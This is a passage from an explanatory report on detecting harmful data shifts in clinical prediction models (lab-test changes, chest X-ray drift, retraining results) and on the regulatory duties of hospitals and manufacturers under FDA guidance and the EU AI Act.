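An alert chart uses only whether each score is above the threshold. Comparing all the scores can reveal more, and it also works before patients' outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, the study of BNP and D-dimer tests mentioned earlier. They used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, the model used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would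 die in hospital within two weeks.

The researchers ran the model on a reference group and on a newer group, then compared the two sets of scores using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

Similarity ranges from close to 0 for very different scores to close to 1 for nearly equal ones. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms nearly cancel. To check whether a result could be chance, the software shuffles the patients between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after testing several methods on data they had deliberately altered, for example by adding noise or swapping inputs.

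They called a shift harmful if it also made the model less accurate.

| Change | Did the test detect a shift? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No | It transferred well |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders |
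| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases |
| High-sensitivity troponin test introduced at two hospitals | No | None reported |

The BNP and D-dimer shifts came from changes in how many tests staff ran, so they are weak evidence of how a new analyzer affects a model. The article is also inconsistent about which of the two changed in 2015. The troponin upgrade was a real change of technology, but the statistical test, which used only the model's scores, did not detect it. The troponin values may still have changed, because troponin was one of many inputs and a change in it could have barely moved the scores. A model that relied heavily on troponin might have failed, so the hospital should check each important input as well as the scores.

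The length of the comparison period also affected the result. The test detected no shift with the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but with a moving 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### What updating gained

Subasri and colleagues also used data from March 2019 to August 2020 to simulate a model that was retrained whenever the test detected a shift. It performed better than a model retrained at fixed intervals. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data when the p-value was below 0.01. Training for longer made the model forget older patterns and overfit to recent patients.

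The article reports that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone. That figure is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the old one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, yet the same article gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same months of data they used to measure the gain, which would make it look larger. Updating plausibly helped, but a hospital should not expect a gain of that size.

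Their results for moving models between hospitals are easier to interpret. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average at both types of hospital. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more and more community data made the model worse at academic hospitals.

### Level accuracy, changing X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied similar tests to 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Their model scored each image for 14 findings. One test compared these scores, another compared the images after a network had reduced each to 512 numbers, and a third combined the two.

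When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, cloudy areas in both lungs became much more common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. The combined test detected the shift after a delay, but a hospital monitoring only this average would have missed it.

The researchers then changed the mix of patients, comparing 4,000 ordinary images with 4,000 in which one group was over-represented. The combined test detected the change with an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but only with an extra 30% of patients aged 65 or older. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, and warned that such tests may protect some groups of patients better than others. Accuracy on individual findings was more sensitive to the change than accuracy averaged across findings, but it was also very noisy.

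The test detected an extra 40% of men with 4,000 images in each group, but with 500 it found nothing significant at any level the researchers tried. Collecting 4,000 images takes ten days at 400 films a day, and more than three months on a single machine taking 40 a day. For a planned upgrade, checking the version number and replaying stored exposures is much faster.

The study varied the patients but not the X-ray machines, so it does not show how quickly these tests would detect a new machine. A new machine alters every image it takes, which should make the change easier to detect, but that needs testing. Kore and colleagues treat a detected shift as a reason to measure accuracy again, which seems right because retraining automatically after every alarm could damage a model that still works.

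### Hospital or manufacturer

When a hospital changes its X-ray machine but keeps the same model, the hospital and the model's manufacturer may each assume that the other is checking whether the model still works. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is named for this problem, and it mentions new laboratory hardware as a change that can make predictions fail. The manufacturer knows which equipment it tested but not what the hospital has just installed. The work could sensibly be divided as follows, preferably in the contract.

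| Change | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| New machine or record system, same model | Gives notice, validates locally and monitors | States which equipment the model supports and investigates faults |
| New version of the model | Treats it as a change of technology and replays past cases | Gives notice and stays within what regulators have approved |
| Hospital retrains the model or uses it for a new purpose | May take on the manufacturer's legal duties | States what the license and approval allow |

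In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to the model, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan could cover support for a new type of scanner, but it governs the manufacturer's changes to the model, so it does not oblige a hospital to retest an unchanged model after buying that scanner.

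The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a draft, dated January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, and these documents are mainly for manufacturers. A US hospital that changes its equipment therefore has to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

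Shared monitoring is at an early stage. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and gave no timetable. In August, ECRI (2026) had begun accepting reports of errors involving AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. These reports depend on someone noticing the error, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model has stopped raising alerts.

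The European Union's AI Act adds duties for hospitals, but most do not apply yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a 2026 agreement settled that the Act's high-risk rules cover AI medical devices, on top of existing device law. The same reform postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The later date applies to most diagnostic models.

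From then on, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals must use a high-risk system as its instructions specify, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also inform the manufacturer and the authorities of risks and incidents. The duty most relevant to new equipment is that a hospital that controls the input data must ensure they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines controls the input data in an obvious sense. If the instructions list the supported machines but omit the new one, using the model on it would probably also breach the duty to follow the instructions.

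The Act does not specify how many films to check or how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. Technical standards could supply these details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

Buying a new X-ray machine does not by itself modify the model, so it should not legally make the hospital a manufacturer, but repairing the model might. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organization takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies another company's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A hospital that plans to retrain a commercial model on its own portable radiographs should therefore agree with the manufacturer beforehand on who will be responsible for the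 result.
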